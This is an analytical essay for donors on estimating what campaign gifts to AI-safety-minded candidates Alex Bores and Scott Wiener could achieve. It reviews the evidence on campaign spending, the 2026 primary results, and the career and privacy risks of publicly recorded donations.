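Simple comparisons between campaign spending and votes are misleading, because popular candidates attract donors and worried incumbents raise extra money. Steven Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, looked at House races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once. Their qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. Levitt found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, or about $250,000 today, added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's share of the vote. In a race with 300,000 voters, that spending would buy fewer than 1,000 votes, at $250 or more each.

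Joshua Kalla and David Broockman were even more pessimistic about general elections in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and similar methods, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman did find signs of persuasion in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose.

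Television may do somewhat better. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties that saw different numbers of advertisements because they were in different television markets. Between 2000 and 2018, advertising had much larger effects in lesser-known races than in presidential ones. But the effects may not last. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded a campaign for governor of Texas to randomize the timing and location of about $2 million of early advertising. Voters moved noticeably towards the candidate, and most of the effect was gone within about a week.

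These studies somewhat support the advisers' choice of races. Bores and Wiener were both seeking open seats in heavily Democratic districts, where voters had to choose between candidates they might not know well. The studies give much less support for spending the same money on a general election between two familiar parties.

Some donors give to politicians who are certain to win, hoping for influence later. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested part of this idea. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had all donated to campaigns, but told only some offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

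A donor who gets a meeting with a legislator may still not get the legislator's vote. In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of PAC gifts and votes in Congress. In three quarters of the results, the gifts had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the intended effect.

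### Diminishing returns and opponents' responses

An estimate of leverage can go out of date within months as other donors give. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Neyman cut his estimate of what a $3,500 gift would do for Bores from 12 extra votes to five. Bores had raised more than expected, and outside groups were spending far more.

Suppose the votes a candidate gains rise with the square root of the total spent in the candidate's support. Raising that total from $19 million to $20 million would then gain only about a ninth as many votes as the first $1 million did. Nobody knows the true curve, and a campaign short of staff may still make good use of hard money when voters are tired of its advertisements. But returns do fall, so a multiplier from early in a campaign may be far too high by the end.

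A large safety gift could also provoke the industry to spend more, just as Leading the Future's spending prompted Michael Cohen's $500,000 gift. If each dollar from one side draws 40 cents of equally effective money from the other, the gift loses 40% of its effect in that race. It may still help elsewhere if the opponent had planned to spend those 40 cents on another race. Attacks can even help their target. Neyman thought Leading the Future's advertisements had improved Bores's chances by earning him favourable news coverage.

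Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Rogelberg, although Mission Local puts Leading the Future's spending at $6 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. A multiplier for Bores therefore had to be based on how much better he would be than Lasher, because comparing him with an opponent of regulation would have greatly inflated it.

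Much of the possible benefit lay outside the district. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Neyman had heard from friends in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions that Leading the Future might punish. A Bores victory could have made those members braver, but his defeat could make them more cautious. If an estimate includes the signal from a win, it should also include the signal from a loss. At the 30% chance of victory that Neyman gave in April, the expected benefit and harm would cancel out if the harm from a loss was 43% as large as the benefit from a win. A single gift barely changes the odds, so its signaling value comes from a small change in the chance of winning. A gift can do harm if it makes the race more famous without making a win more likely.

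### Questions for an adviser who gives a multiplier

- What is the comparison? "Five times as good" means little until the adviser says whether the alternative is an average charity, the best lobbying group or the charity that the donor supports now.
- Does the number describe the next dollar or the average one, and when did the adviser last update it?
- What would happen without the gift? The adviser should say who would win the election instead, or how likely the bill is to pass anyway, and whether another donor would fill the gap.
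- Which assumption matters most, and what happens to the answer if it is wrong by a factor of three?
- How much of the estimate comes from moral views or predictions about AI that the donor may not share?
- Does it allow for opponents' spending, and for the damage if the candidate loses or the bill fails?
- What would the donor lose by waiting three months? A filing deadline is a better answer than a general sense of urgency.
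- What did the adviser recommend before, with what stated chances of success, and how did all of those recommendations turn out?
- Does the adviser work for, give to or raise money for the recipient?
- If the reasoning has to stay private, can someone the donor trusts, and who doesn't already agree with the adviser, read it in full?

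## Estimating what a campaign gift buys: the Bores appeal

Neyman published his appeal for Alex Bores on October 20, 2025, the day Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district. Dickens then checked the arithmetic, and Neyman revised it in the spring. Bores lost the race in June 2026.

The district covers the middle of Manhattan, and its incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. It is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary wins the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. The favourite, at 50–60%, was Micah Lasher, a state legislator who had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul.

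Neyman estimated how much a gift would change Bores's chance of winning, and then how much good a win would do.

### From dollars to a chance of winning

Neyman estimated that in a primary with little press coverage, a campaign can gain one more vote by spending another $100 on advertisements and flyers. He tripled this to $300 because he expected a well-funded race and because advertising in New York is expensive. A "vote" here means a net gain of one over the strongest opponent, so persuading a Lasher supporter to switch to Bores counts as two.

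At that price, $300,000 gains 1,000 votes, which change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000. To estimate roughly how likely that was, Neyman assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. With three main candidates, Bores had a two in three chance of being in the top two and, if he was, a one in two chance of finishing second. Multiplying these three chances gives 1 in 90, or about 1.1%.

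He also ran a slightly better model. He guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, the city council member Erik Bottcher 15%, and other candidates 25%. He then drew random vote shares around those guesses from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to generate shares that add up to 100%. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45% of the draws. About 90,000 people vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, and the chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes is about 1.6%.

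So $300,000 buys 1.6 percentage points of winning chance, or about $190,000 per point.

Neyman then adjusted for timing, because strong early fundraising helps a candidate win endorsements. Bottcher raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record, and got good headlines for it. Political operatives told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. He used factors near the low end, 2 for gifts in 2025 and 2.5 for gifts on launch day, because operatives have an interest in making donors hurry. Dividing $190,000 by 2.5 gives about $75,000 per point for launch-day gifts.

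The last adjustment was for the industry's response. Suppose Bores raised an extra $1 million on the first day. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that Leading the Future would enter the race anyway, in which case it might spend $300,000 more. He also thought the extra money would add five percentage points to the chance that it entered at all, and that if it did it would spend about $2 million. He valued its dollars at a quarter of an early gift to the campaign, partly because super PAC money does less to attract endorsements. The share of the $1 million that opponents would cancel is then:

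(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) ÷ 4 ÷ $1,000,000 = 8.5%

Neyman rounded this up to 10%. In his final estimate, raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point cost about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025. A donor who gave the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day would have raised that chance by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200.

Half of that $7,000 was for the general election, and donors get that half back if the candidate loses the primary. Neyman still recommended giving all of it. He thought at least half the value of a gift lay in making the campaign look strong, which the second $3,500 also did. With an 80% chance of a refund, its expected cost was only $700. (Refunds can be slow. A donor to an earlier campaign waited about nine months.)

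### How much of this rests on evidence

| Input | Neyman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 90,000 | Results of earlier primaries |
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Turnout, plus guesses about vote shares and how uncertain they were |
| Price of one more vote | $300 | Experts' casual remarks, tripled for this race |
| Extra value of early money | 2 to 2.5 times | Operatives' estimates, taken at the low end |
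| Loss to opponents' response | 10% | Guesses, partly from what the crypto industry's super PAC spent in 2024 |

Turnout is the only measured number in the estimate, and it is less reliable than it looks. Dickens confirmed the figure of about 90,000 for 2020, 2022 and 2024, but found only 45,000 votes in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016, and couldn't explain the jump. Neyman said he had no good source for the $100 figure that the price of a vote depends on.

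In *Epistemic spot check*, published three weeks after the appeal, Dickens rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges. He agreed with all of Neyman's simplifications, but objected mainly to the use of single numbers for inputs that nobody knows precisely.

Neyman and Dickens each gave a 50% interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Neyman's was $40,000 to $170,000 for gifts on launch day, which Dickens converted to $49,000 to $210,000 for gifts later in 2025. Dickens's own interval for those later gifts was $36,000 to $380,000. On his figures, there was an even chance that a $7,000 gift in November 2025 would add between 0.02 and 0.19 percentage points.

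Most of the extra width comes from the price of a vote. The top of Dickens's 50% interval for that price was ten times the bottom. He had spent 15 minutes looking for studies and thought another five to ten hours could give him a figure he was more confident in. The next most important inputs were the adjustments for early money and for the opponents' response, and he called both numbers "completely made up." He suspected 10% was too low for the opponents' response but had no evidence for a better number.

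Dickens's check shows that the calculation is sound if its inputs are. It only weakly supports the inputs, because for most of them he started from Neyman's guesses and asked whether they seemed reasonable.

### What a win would be worth

Dickens stopped at the election and called the next step much harder. Neyman estimated that having Bores in Congress would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. He multiplied four numbers:

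5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

The 5% is how much lower Neyman thinks the risk is if the US government makes generally wise decisions about AI instead of unwise ones. The 10% is Congress's share of those decisions, weighted by importance. The 2% is how much better Bores would make Congress on AI. Neyman doubled the result because he expected about half of Bores's impact to come from outside the House. If Bores won the seat, Neyman gave him a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

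At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, an expected win costs $8.5 million. Neyman used this figure, the cost of a small change multiplied by 100, to compare a gift to Bores with other uses of the same money. He warned that it didn't mean $8.5 million would win the election.

For technical research, he guessed that Bores could direct an average of $50 million a year of federal money into safety work by getting provisions into spending bills worth trillions of dollars. The grants would be worse than those AI safety donors make, but far larger in total. For policy work, he guessed that a training programme could create one new career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million, so the $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought these were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress.

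None of the four factors has been measured. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the combined estimate would typically be off by a factor of about nine. The benefit of a win could then be anywhere from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 550. A donor faces similar uncertainty about the alternatives, since nobody has measured how much a research grant reduces existential risk either. The $85,000 figure is more precise than the estimated value of a win, but the final answer depends equally on both.

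The 2% is especially doubtful because Lasher, the likely alternative to Bores, also supported AI regulation. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. If Lasher would do half as much for AI safety as Bores, the value of a Bores win falls by half.

One reader of the appeal doubted that Bores was any better than an average Democrat. Bores had called the pro-safety position "the pro-innovation position", and the reader feared that he would oppose a ban on developing the most advanced AI if one became politically possible. His later platform partly addresses this concern. Transformer reports that he called for independent safety testing of the most advanced models and for contingency plans that might include a kill switch, but he did not campaign for a ban.

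### The spring revision

On April 27, 2026, two months before the primary, Neyman published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, but expected a $3,500 gift to produce five votes, at $700 each. The gift would raise Bores's chance of winning by little more than 0.01 percentage points.

A reader pointed out that the October figures implied a gain of 0.04 points for the same $3,500, and Neyman expanded a footnote to explain why his new estimate was lower. Without the bonus for early money, his October price was $190,000 per point. The race had stayed close, which made a gift about 1.5 times as valuable. But the race now had more money in it, and Neyman had become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending in general, which together divided a gift's value by about 2.5. The new price was about $190,000 × 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or a little over $310,000 per point,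 nearly four times the launch-day price.

Some of this decline also applies to gifts already made. A campaign that received $3,500 in October and spent it on advertising in May had to compete with all the other advertising that month. On Neyman's launch-day figures, 40% of a gift's value came from what it could buy and 60% from making the campaign look strong. If the crowded race cut the first part by a factor of 2.5 and left the second unchanged, a launch-day gift lost about a quarter of its estimated value. The estimate for most of the remaining value relied on what operatives had told Neyman about early money. Nadler and Hochul did endorse Lasher, as Neyman had expected.

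Neyman also thought a win had become more valuable. News coverage had made Bores prominent, so other Democrats in the House would be more likely to follow him on AI, and he would have a better chance of reaching higher office. Neyman didn't put numbers on these changes, but he still considered a gift to Bores substantially better than any other available gift for making AI go well.

The revision also lowers the multiplier of 25 that Neyman gave in December, when a percentage point cost about $105,000. If a point costs $310,000 and a win is worth the same as before, the multiplier falls to about 8. Taking the square root to correct for overestimates reduces it to about 2.9. That is enough to justify losing the deduction on a cash gift, for which the break-even multiplier is about 1.5. It leaves little room for error if the donor would otherwise have given a charity shares that had risen greatly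 in value, because the break-even multiplier is then about 2.4.

Neyman also lowered his suggested gift from $7,000 to $3,500. The other $3,500 was meant for the general election, and it could no longer make Bores look strong because he would publish no more fundraising totals before the primary.

He suggested volunteering as an alternative. He guessed that phoning or canvassing strangers would gain one vote for every five to ten hours of work, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might gain one an hour. If donations gained a vote for every $700, phoning strangers was better than donating for anyone who valued their time at less than about $100 an hour. An hour with acquaintances could do as much as a $700 gift, and it had no effect on the volunteer's taxes.

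### The result and the spending

Bores lost on June 23, 2026. With 87% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%. If turnout was about 90,000, as Neyman had expected, the four-point gap was roughly 3,600 votes.

AI-focused groups spent over $27 million on the race. The table uses Transformer's figures and adds the money that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to support Lasher for his own reasons.

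| Source | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people close to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

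Counting only the AI groups, AI safety donors outspent the industry by more than two to one, but Bores lost. With Bloomberg's money included, Lasher had about $18 million in outside support, and spending on the two sides was nearly equal. The loss is therefore poor evidence that spending on Bores had no effect, because the two sides' spending may have roughly offset each other.

Leading the Future spent about four times the $2 million that Neyman had guessed. He had based his guess on what Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent on House races in 2024. But Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, so the better comparison was with candidates Fairshake had made examples of, such as Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake spent more than $40 million opposing Brown.

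This mistake affects the estimate less than its size suggests, because the estimate depends on how much opposition spending each extra dollar for Bores provoked. Leading the Future might have spent the same amount however much he raised. Even if both of Neyman's figures for its extra spending had been four times too low, opponents would have cancelled 34% of an early gift instead of 8.5%, and the launch-day price would have been about $115,000 per point instead of $85,000.

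The estimated price of a vote seems less reliable, so it doesn't establish that a few hundred more donors could have won the seat. At $300 each, 3,600 votes would have cost about $1.1 million, and at the April price of $700 about $2.5 million. But at $300 a vote, the $19 million for Bores should have gained him 63,000 votes, about twice as many as he got if turnout was 90,000. Even at $700 it should have gained him 27,000, which would mean that he had almost no support of his own. Either the price rose far above $700 during the last weeks, when much of the money arrived, or outside groups bought votes much less efficiently than a campaign does. Only the first explanation would make late gifts to the campaign a bad deal too, and the result doesn't show which is right.

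On Neyman's figures, the $450,000 in hard money from AI company employees would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about four percentage points if they had given it all in late 2025, or by about one and a half points if they had given it all in April.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Bores had a 10% chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61%. On the day before the election, Bores had 31% and Lasher 68%. The other candidates had fallen from 29% to almost nothing, and Bores had picked up most of what they lost. Lasher had gone from about six times as likely to win as Bores to about twice as likely. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April. By May he led in some polls, and none showed a gap of more than four points.

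Some observers credit his opponents for how close Bores came to winning. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued similarly the day before the vote that methods that had worked for the crypto industry did not work for AI. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future because its attacks had turned a sleepy primary into national news.

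If they are right, Neyman should have added value for the opponents' response instead of deducting 10%, because any attacks a gift provoked would also have helped Bores. But Bores gained ground in the same months that allied groups spent $19 million on him, and no one can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the money. Calvin also works for a group that lobbies for AI safety rules, so he has a reason to present the attacks as a mistake. Neyman agreed in April that the attacks had helped Bores, but he didn't conclude that Leading the Future had blundered. He thought it aimed to frighten other politicians by taking credit for a loss that was likely anyway.

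Leading the Future took little public credit for Bores's defeat. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto responded with a general statement about national regulation "with strong and smart guardrails." The defeat may therefore have damaged the cause less than donors feared. But private advice to members of Congress matters more here than press statements, and the public rarely learns what that advice was.

### What one defeat can show

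Neyman had said in April that Bores had a 70% chance of losing, so the loss is only weak evidence about his judgement. If a donor had thought Neyman's 30% chance of winning and a sceptic's 10% were equally likely to be right, the defeat should lower the donor's probability that Neyman was right from 50% to about 44%.

The result is even weaker evidence of what a gift was worth. Neyman estimated in April that a $3,500 gift had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of deciding the election. Whether he was exactly right or wrong by a factor of ten, almost every such gift would change nothing, including gifts to candidates who won. Donors therefore can't use the result to check his estimate. A narrow loss doesn't prove that the gifts were worthwhile either. Someone who gave $3,500 to Bores in April was no closer to changing the result with a gap of 3,600 votes than with a gap of 10,000.

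The margin of Bores's loss is more informative than the loss itself. Neyman's October simulation implied roughly a 6% chance that Bores would lose by less than four points and about a 74% chance that he would lose by more. A loss of around four points is mild evidence against the view that he had no chance, and it supports Neyman's decision in April to treat the race as closer than he had first expected.

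One race can also test individual inputs to the estimate. Neyman underestimated both the opposition's budget and the money allies would bring. The second mistake probably hurt the estimate more, because the allies' money made each further gift less useful. For the next appeal, a donor can ask what a gift would buy if the race became the most expensive of its kind. The price of a vote needs other evidence, such as experiments in which primary campaigns choose at random where to advertise. Because Bores lost, this race can't test the estimated value of a win.

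### The appeal for Wiener

Neyman's second appeal, on October 22, was for Scott Wiener, whose chances depended on whether Nancy Pelosi retired. Neyman gave him a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she didn't. With a 60% chance that she would retire, his overall chance was about 31%.

He used a launch-day gift to Bores as his unit of value. A Wiener win would be worth 0.875 of a Bores win, he estimated, because Wiener seemed less certain to put AI first but more likely to reach higher office. Money would go 90% as far as it did for Bores if Pelosi retired, and 30% as far if she ran again:

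0.6 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.875 ≈ 0.58

Neyman added 0.06 because a strong start by Wiener might persuade Pelosi to retire. He added another 0.11 for strengthening Wiener's ties with AI safety advocates, after sponsoring SB 1047 had hurt Wiener politically. The total was 0.75.

Waiting for Pelosi's decision scored lower. It was worth 0.46, plus 0.4 times the value of the donor's alternative use of the money if she stayed. Neyman rated nearly every alternative at less than 0.2, so on his figures waiting was worth at most 0.54. Waiting was the best choice only for donors who rated the alternative between 0.72 and 0.77, and those who rated it higher should not have given to Wiener at all. This advice was sensitive to Neyman's assumption that a later gift would lose 20% of its value. If it lost only 10%, he said, some donors would do better to wait.

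The original calculation also didn't account for the fact that a win would take Wiener out of the California Senate two years early, since he could have stayed through 2028. Neyman added a note about this after publication. He thought it was almost cancelled by another effect he had left out: if Wiener lost, he would spend those two years in the state senate with closer ties to AI safety advocates.

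Pelosi retired, and Wiener won the seat in November 2026 and takes office on January 3, 2027. Based on Neyman's estimates, a donor who gave to both Bores and Wiener in October could have expected about half a win between them, and one of them won. That is a respectable start for an adviser, but it doesn't show that the donations caused the win. Wiener had already raised $1 million before he announced, and San Francisco voters knew him well. The most important event in the race was Pelosi's decision, and Neyman thought that even $1 million of gifts would have only a small effect on it.

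Neither Neyman nor the other advisers seem to have published a retrospective on either race. Neyman wrote in October 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised to recommend two or three more candidates about as strongly in 2027 and 2028. Donors who receive those appeals could reasonably ask him first how much he now thinks it costs to gain a vote.

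## Counting the personal costs of a public gift

Neyman's appeal for Bores told readers to think about their careers before donating. Campaign gifts are public, Bores is a Democrat, and Neyman guessed that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants because they had given to Democrats. A researcher who might want a federal job could lose more from this than from giving up the deduction.

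### What a donor reveals

Campaigns must report the name, mailing address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. They don't have to name smaller donors, as ActBlue's *The Small-dollar Donor's Guide to FEC Filings* explains. But ActBlue, an online platform that processes gifts to Democrats, must name everyone whose money it passes on to a candidate, so even a $25 gift made online usually ends up on the public record. Neyman's appeal sent its readers to ActBlue.

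Anyone can search the FEC's records by a donor's name, employer, occupation or city. The FEC's downloadable files include the donor's ZIP code but not the street address. According to the FEC's *Your Guide to Researching Public Records*, nobody may sell the information or use it for fundraising or commerce. These restrictions don't prevent a government official from looking up a job applicant.

Journalists often search donation records by employer. The Washington Free Beacon's *New York Times, Federal Reserve, Harvard, Columbia Employees Pour Campaign Cash*, published in November 2026, named staff members who had given to Democrats, including an economist at the New York Fed who gave two candidates $1,750 each. A gift can also embarrass the donor's employer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* used donations by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and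 investors to question the government's decision to approve the company as a supplier.

Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups generally leave no such record, so a donor can pay for lobbying in private. But *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an October 2025 guide that Neyman recommended to his readers, rates helping a candidate through outside groups as less than a fifth as effective as a direct gift, except in rare cases.

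### Neyman's test

Neyman compares the good a gift does with the good the donor might fail to do later in government, measuring both as fractions of the good of electing Bores. Let p be the chance that the donor will want a federal job, and let r be the good they would do in that job, on that scale.

He estimated that $7,000 given on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points. He expected a few similar candidates in later years, and thought that a donor who gave to all the best ones would do about three times as much good as one who gave only to Bores. That would make the total benefit about 0.2% of a win.

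Next comes the cost. Neyman thinks there is a 50% chance that the donor will face an administration that discriminates by political donations. If so, he thinks there is a 20% chance that a technical researcher who wants a federal job will miss out on one because of their donations. The expected cost is:

0.5 × 0.2 × p × r = 0.1 × p × r

This cost equals the benefit of 0.2% when p × r is 2%, so a technical researcher should give if p × r is below 2%. For policy researchers, Neyman doubles the 20% figure to 40% because he expects more discrimination in policy jobs, which lowers their limit to 1%.

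One of Neyman's examples is Alice, a technical safety researcher who has never given to Democrats and doesn't expect to work in government. He guesses that p is 5–10% and r is 1–3% for a typical researcher like her. Even at the top of both ranges, p × r is 0.3%. Alice's gifts would lose an expected 0.03% of a win and gain 0.2%, so she should give.

Another example is Bob, a junior policy researcher at a nonpartisan think tank in Washington. He has never donated either, but there is a real possibility he will want a federal job in the next few years. Neyman thinks Bob probably shouldn't give, though he doesn't put numbers on the case. If p is 40% and r is 3%, for example, p × r is 1.2%, which is over the limit. The expected loss from Bob's gifts would be 0.24% of a win, and the gain would be 0.2%. The answer changes if Bob strongly objects to what the Trump administration is doing, because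 he would then be a poor fit for a policy job in it and would have less to lose.

Estimating r is awkward, as Neyman admits, because people have to rate their own importance against that of a member of Congress. They also have to subtract the good that the person hired instead of them would do. The test covers only the good done for the world, so it omits the personal loss to a researcher who misses out on a job they wanted. Neyman leaves each reader to weigh that loss.

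### Why a small first gift can be the worst choice

Larger gifts do more good, but much of the harm to the donor's career comes with the first donation. A gift of $250 does 1/28 as much good as one of $7,000. If it does the same harm to the donor's career, the limit for a technical researcher drops from 2% to about 0.07%. Alice, at 0.3%, should give $7,000 but not $250. Neyman therefore advises people who work on AI safety to give a lot or nothing if they have no recent gifts to Democrats on record.

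If Alice led an important safety team, Neyman would call her case borderline. If she had also given $1,000 to a Democrat in 2022, he would say she should probably give to Bores, because she would already face many of the drawbacks of a public donation.

All the evidence that tiny gifts harm careers is second-hand. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, a forum post from May 2025, says that several people in AI governance described colleagues who had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs with gifts of under $10. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* gives a second-hand account of someone who missed a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. It also says that small gifts are easier to overcome than large ones. The harm therefore depends partly on the size of the gift, and Neyman's scaling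 somewhat exaggerates the case against small gifts.

### A dispute over whether anyone looks

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, thought effective altruists were "far too paranoid" about donations hurting their careers. "Nobody cares," he wrote, because people don't look up each other's donations. He also thought a donor could easily defend a gift to one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously. And he argued that people forget, giving the example of J.D. Vance, who became Trump's vice president after suggesting that Trump might be "America's Hitler".

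A commenter who writes as Dicentra called this "irresponsible advice" for anyone seriously considering a government job. People working in government had told Dicentra that the administration was illegally checking whether applicants had a record of supporting Democrats. Dicentra had also looked up other people's donations, though not for hiring.

Nine days later, Abramovitch wrote that he might pull back on his first point "by maybe 20% or so". He put more weight on a different argument, that people greatly overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years.

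Dicentra was right about the first point. Vance is also a weak example, because few applicants can offer a president as much as a senator can. But Abramovitch's later argument is good, and Neyman's test already includes it. Alice should give because p is low, even though the test assumes that officials may well look her up.

### What is known about political screening

The best evidence concerns political appointees, the roughly 4,000 people who help a president carry out an agenda and usually leave with the administration. According to Fortune (2025), a White House official told Bloomberg in March 2025 that candidates must pass a background check, including a review of their political donations, before they get an offer. Other people familiar with the process said a candidate could overcome a red flag only if a senior official personally vouched for them. Presidents may generally choose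 appointees by their politics, so this screening is mostly legal.

Most federal employees are career civil servants, and federal law forbids hiring them based on political affiliation. In the administration's first week, the Associated Press reported that screening teams were examining career staff as well as new applicants (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Later that year the government began asking applicants for career jobs to write an essay on how they would advance Trump's policies. More than 70,000 job postings included the question, according to the unions that sued over it. The personnel office defended the question as optional. On September 11, 2026, a federal judge ordered agencies to stop asking it (Raymond, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*), but he found that he couldn't stop them from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge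 halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). The case is firm evidence that applicants for career jobs were asked political questions, but it wasn't about donations.

Claims that political donations hurt people in career government jobs are harder to confirm. In October 2026 The Washington Sun reported that State Department leaders had asked career diplomats seeking senior posts how they voted in the last three presidential elections. Any donation to a Democrat would disqualify them, according to The New Republic's summary of the report, *State Department Unveils Plan to Only Promote Trump Supporters*. The Sun had six sources, three of whom had spoken directly to diplomats who were asked these questions. The department called the idea an "absurd premise", according to the Hindustan Times' *US State Department rejects report of foreign service officers' loyalty to Trump*. *Trump's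 political loyalty tests aren't just wrong, they're illegal* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, reports that the diplomats' union said several people had reported inappropriate political questions, but that it couldn't confirm that anyone's politics had affected an assignment.

One former official has made a similar claim under his own name. Brian Driscoll, whom the administration chose for the FBI's second-highest post and later fired, said the incoming director told him the appointment would be no problem as long as he had not donated to the Democratic Party or voted for Kamala Harris (IBTimes UK, *Fired FBI Official Claims Kash Patel Asked if He Voted*). Driscoll is suing over his dismissal, and the FBI didn't respond to CNN's questions about what he said.

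The case closest to AI safety concerned a candidate's former employer. In April 2026 the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom it had picked to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. If the Post is right, Anthropic researchers who avoid donating to protect their chances of a government job may have already hurt those chances by working at Anthropic.

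No published case seems to show an AI safety researcher losing an ordinary technical job in government because of a donation. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, which drew on consultations with about seven policy people, reports no such story about any civil service job. Its informed guess is that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20% harder to become a civil servant, and that donations matter little for technical jobs below the leadership level. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so donation checks could be more common than the known cases suggest.

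The reports since October 2025 make Neyman's 50% chance of discrimination look low for leadership and policy jobs. If discrimination were certain, his limits would fall by half, to 1% for technical researchers and 0.5% for policy researchers. Alice should still give, and the case against Bob giving would be stronger.

The price of a win matters more. By April 2026 Neyman was suggesting gifts of $3,500, when raising the chance of winning by one percentage point cost a little over $310,000. If later candidates were equally expensive, the limit for a technical researcher fell to about 0.34%, barely above Alice's 0.3%. If discrimination were also certain, the limit would be 0.17%, and Alice should not give. Neyman also thought a Bores win had become more valuable by then, which would lower Alice's r somewhat. His advice to technical researchers was therefore much safer on launch day than in the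 spring.

### Privacy and immigration

After publishing the appeal, Neyman added a warning that donating might expose personal information. He expected that the vast majority of people wouldn't mind, but invited anyone especially worried about privacy to contact him. Campaigns must report donors' mailing addresses, so people who don't want strangers to know where they live have more reason to hesitate.

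Some green card holders told Neyman they feared that a donation could harm their applications for citizenship. He guessed, without citing any cases, that giving to Democrats had a 1–2% chance of preventing someone from becoming a citizen, mostly in scenarios where the United States became much more like a dictatorship. Losing the chance of citizenship could be far worse for a donor than losing a job opportunity, so even a small risk may be a good reason not to give.

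### Fewer donors

Career risk is greatest for the people AI safety candidates would otherwise ask first, because someone worried enough about AI to give $7,000 is also unusually likely to consider a government job. This risk also discourages gifts to some candidates more than others. Under the Trump administration, giving to Republicans is much safer than giving to Democrats, unless the Republican has opposed Trump. Bores and Wiener, the two candidates Neyman rated highest, are both Democrats.

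Many people may be holding back from political donations to protect their chances at government jobs they will never seek. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* calls it hard to imagine that the government would ever urgently need more than 40 people from the field, about 5% of those qualified, which implies a pool of about 800. If the other 760 could legally donate and each gave one candidate $7,000, they would provide $5.3 million.

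The guide therefore recommends that only the best candidates for government, and people already pursuing policy careers, hold back from donating. It includes a quiz that awards four points for a security clearance and three for leading an organization, and subtracts points for past gifts to Democrats. It advises anyone who scores at least 11 to avoid giving to Democrats. The writer calls the scoring "kind of silly" but prefers it to vague worry. In the writer's experience, policy people often donate and technical people often don't, the opposite of what the guide recommends.

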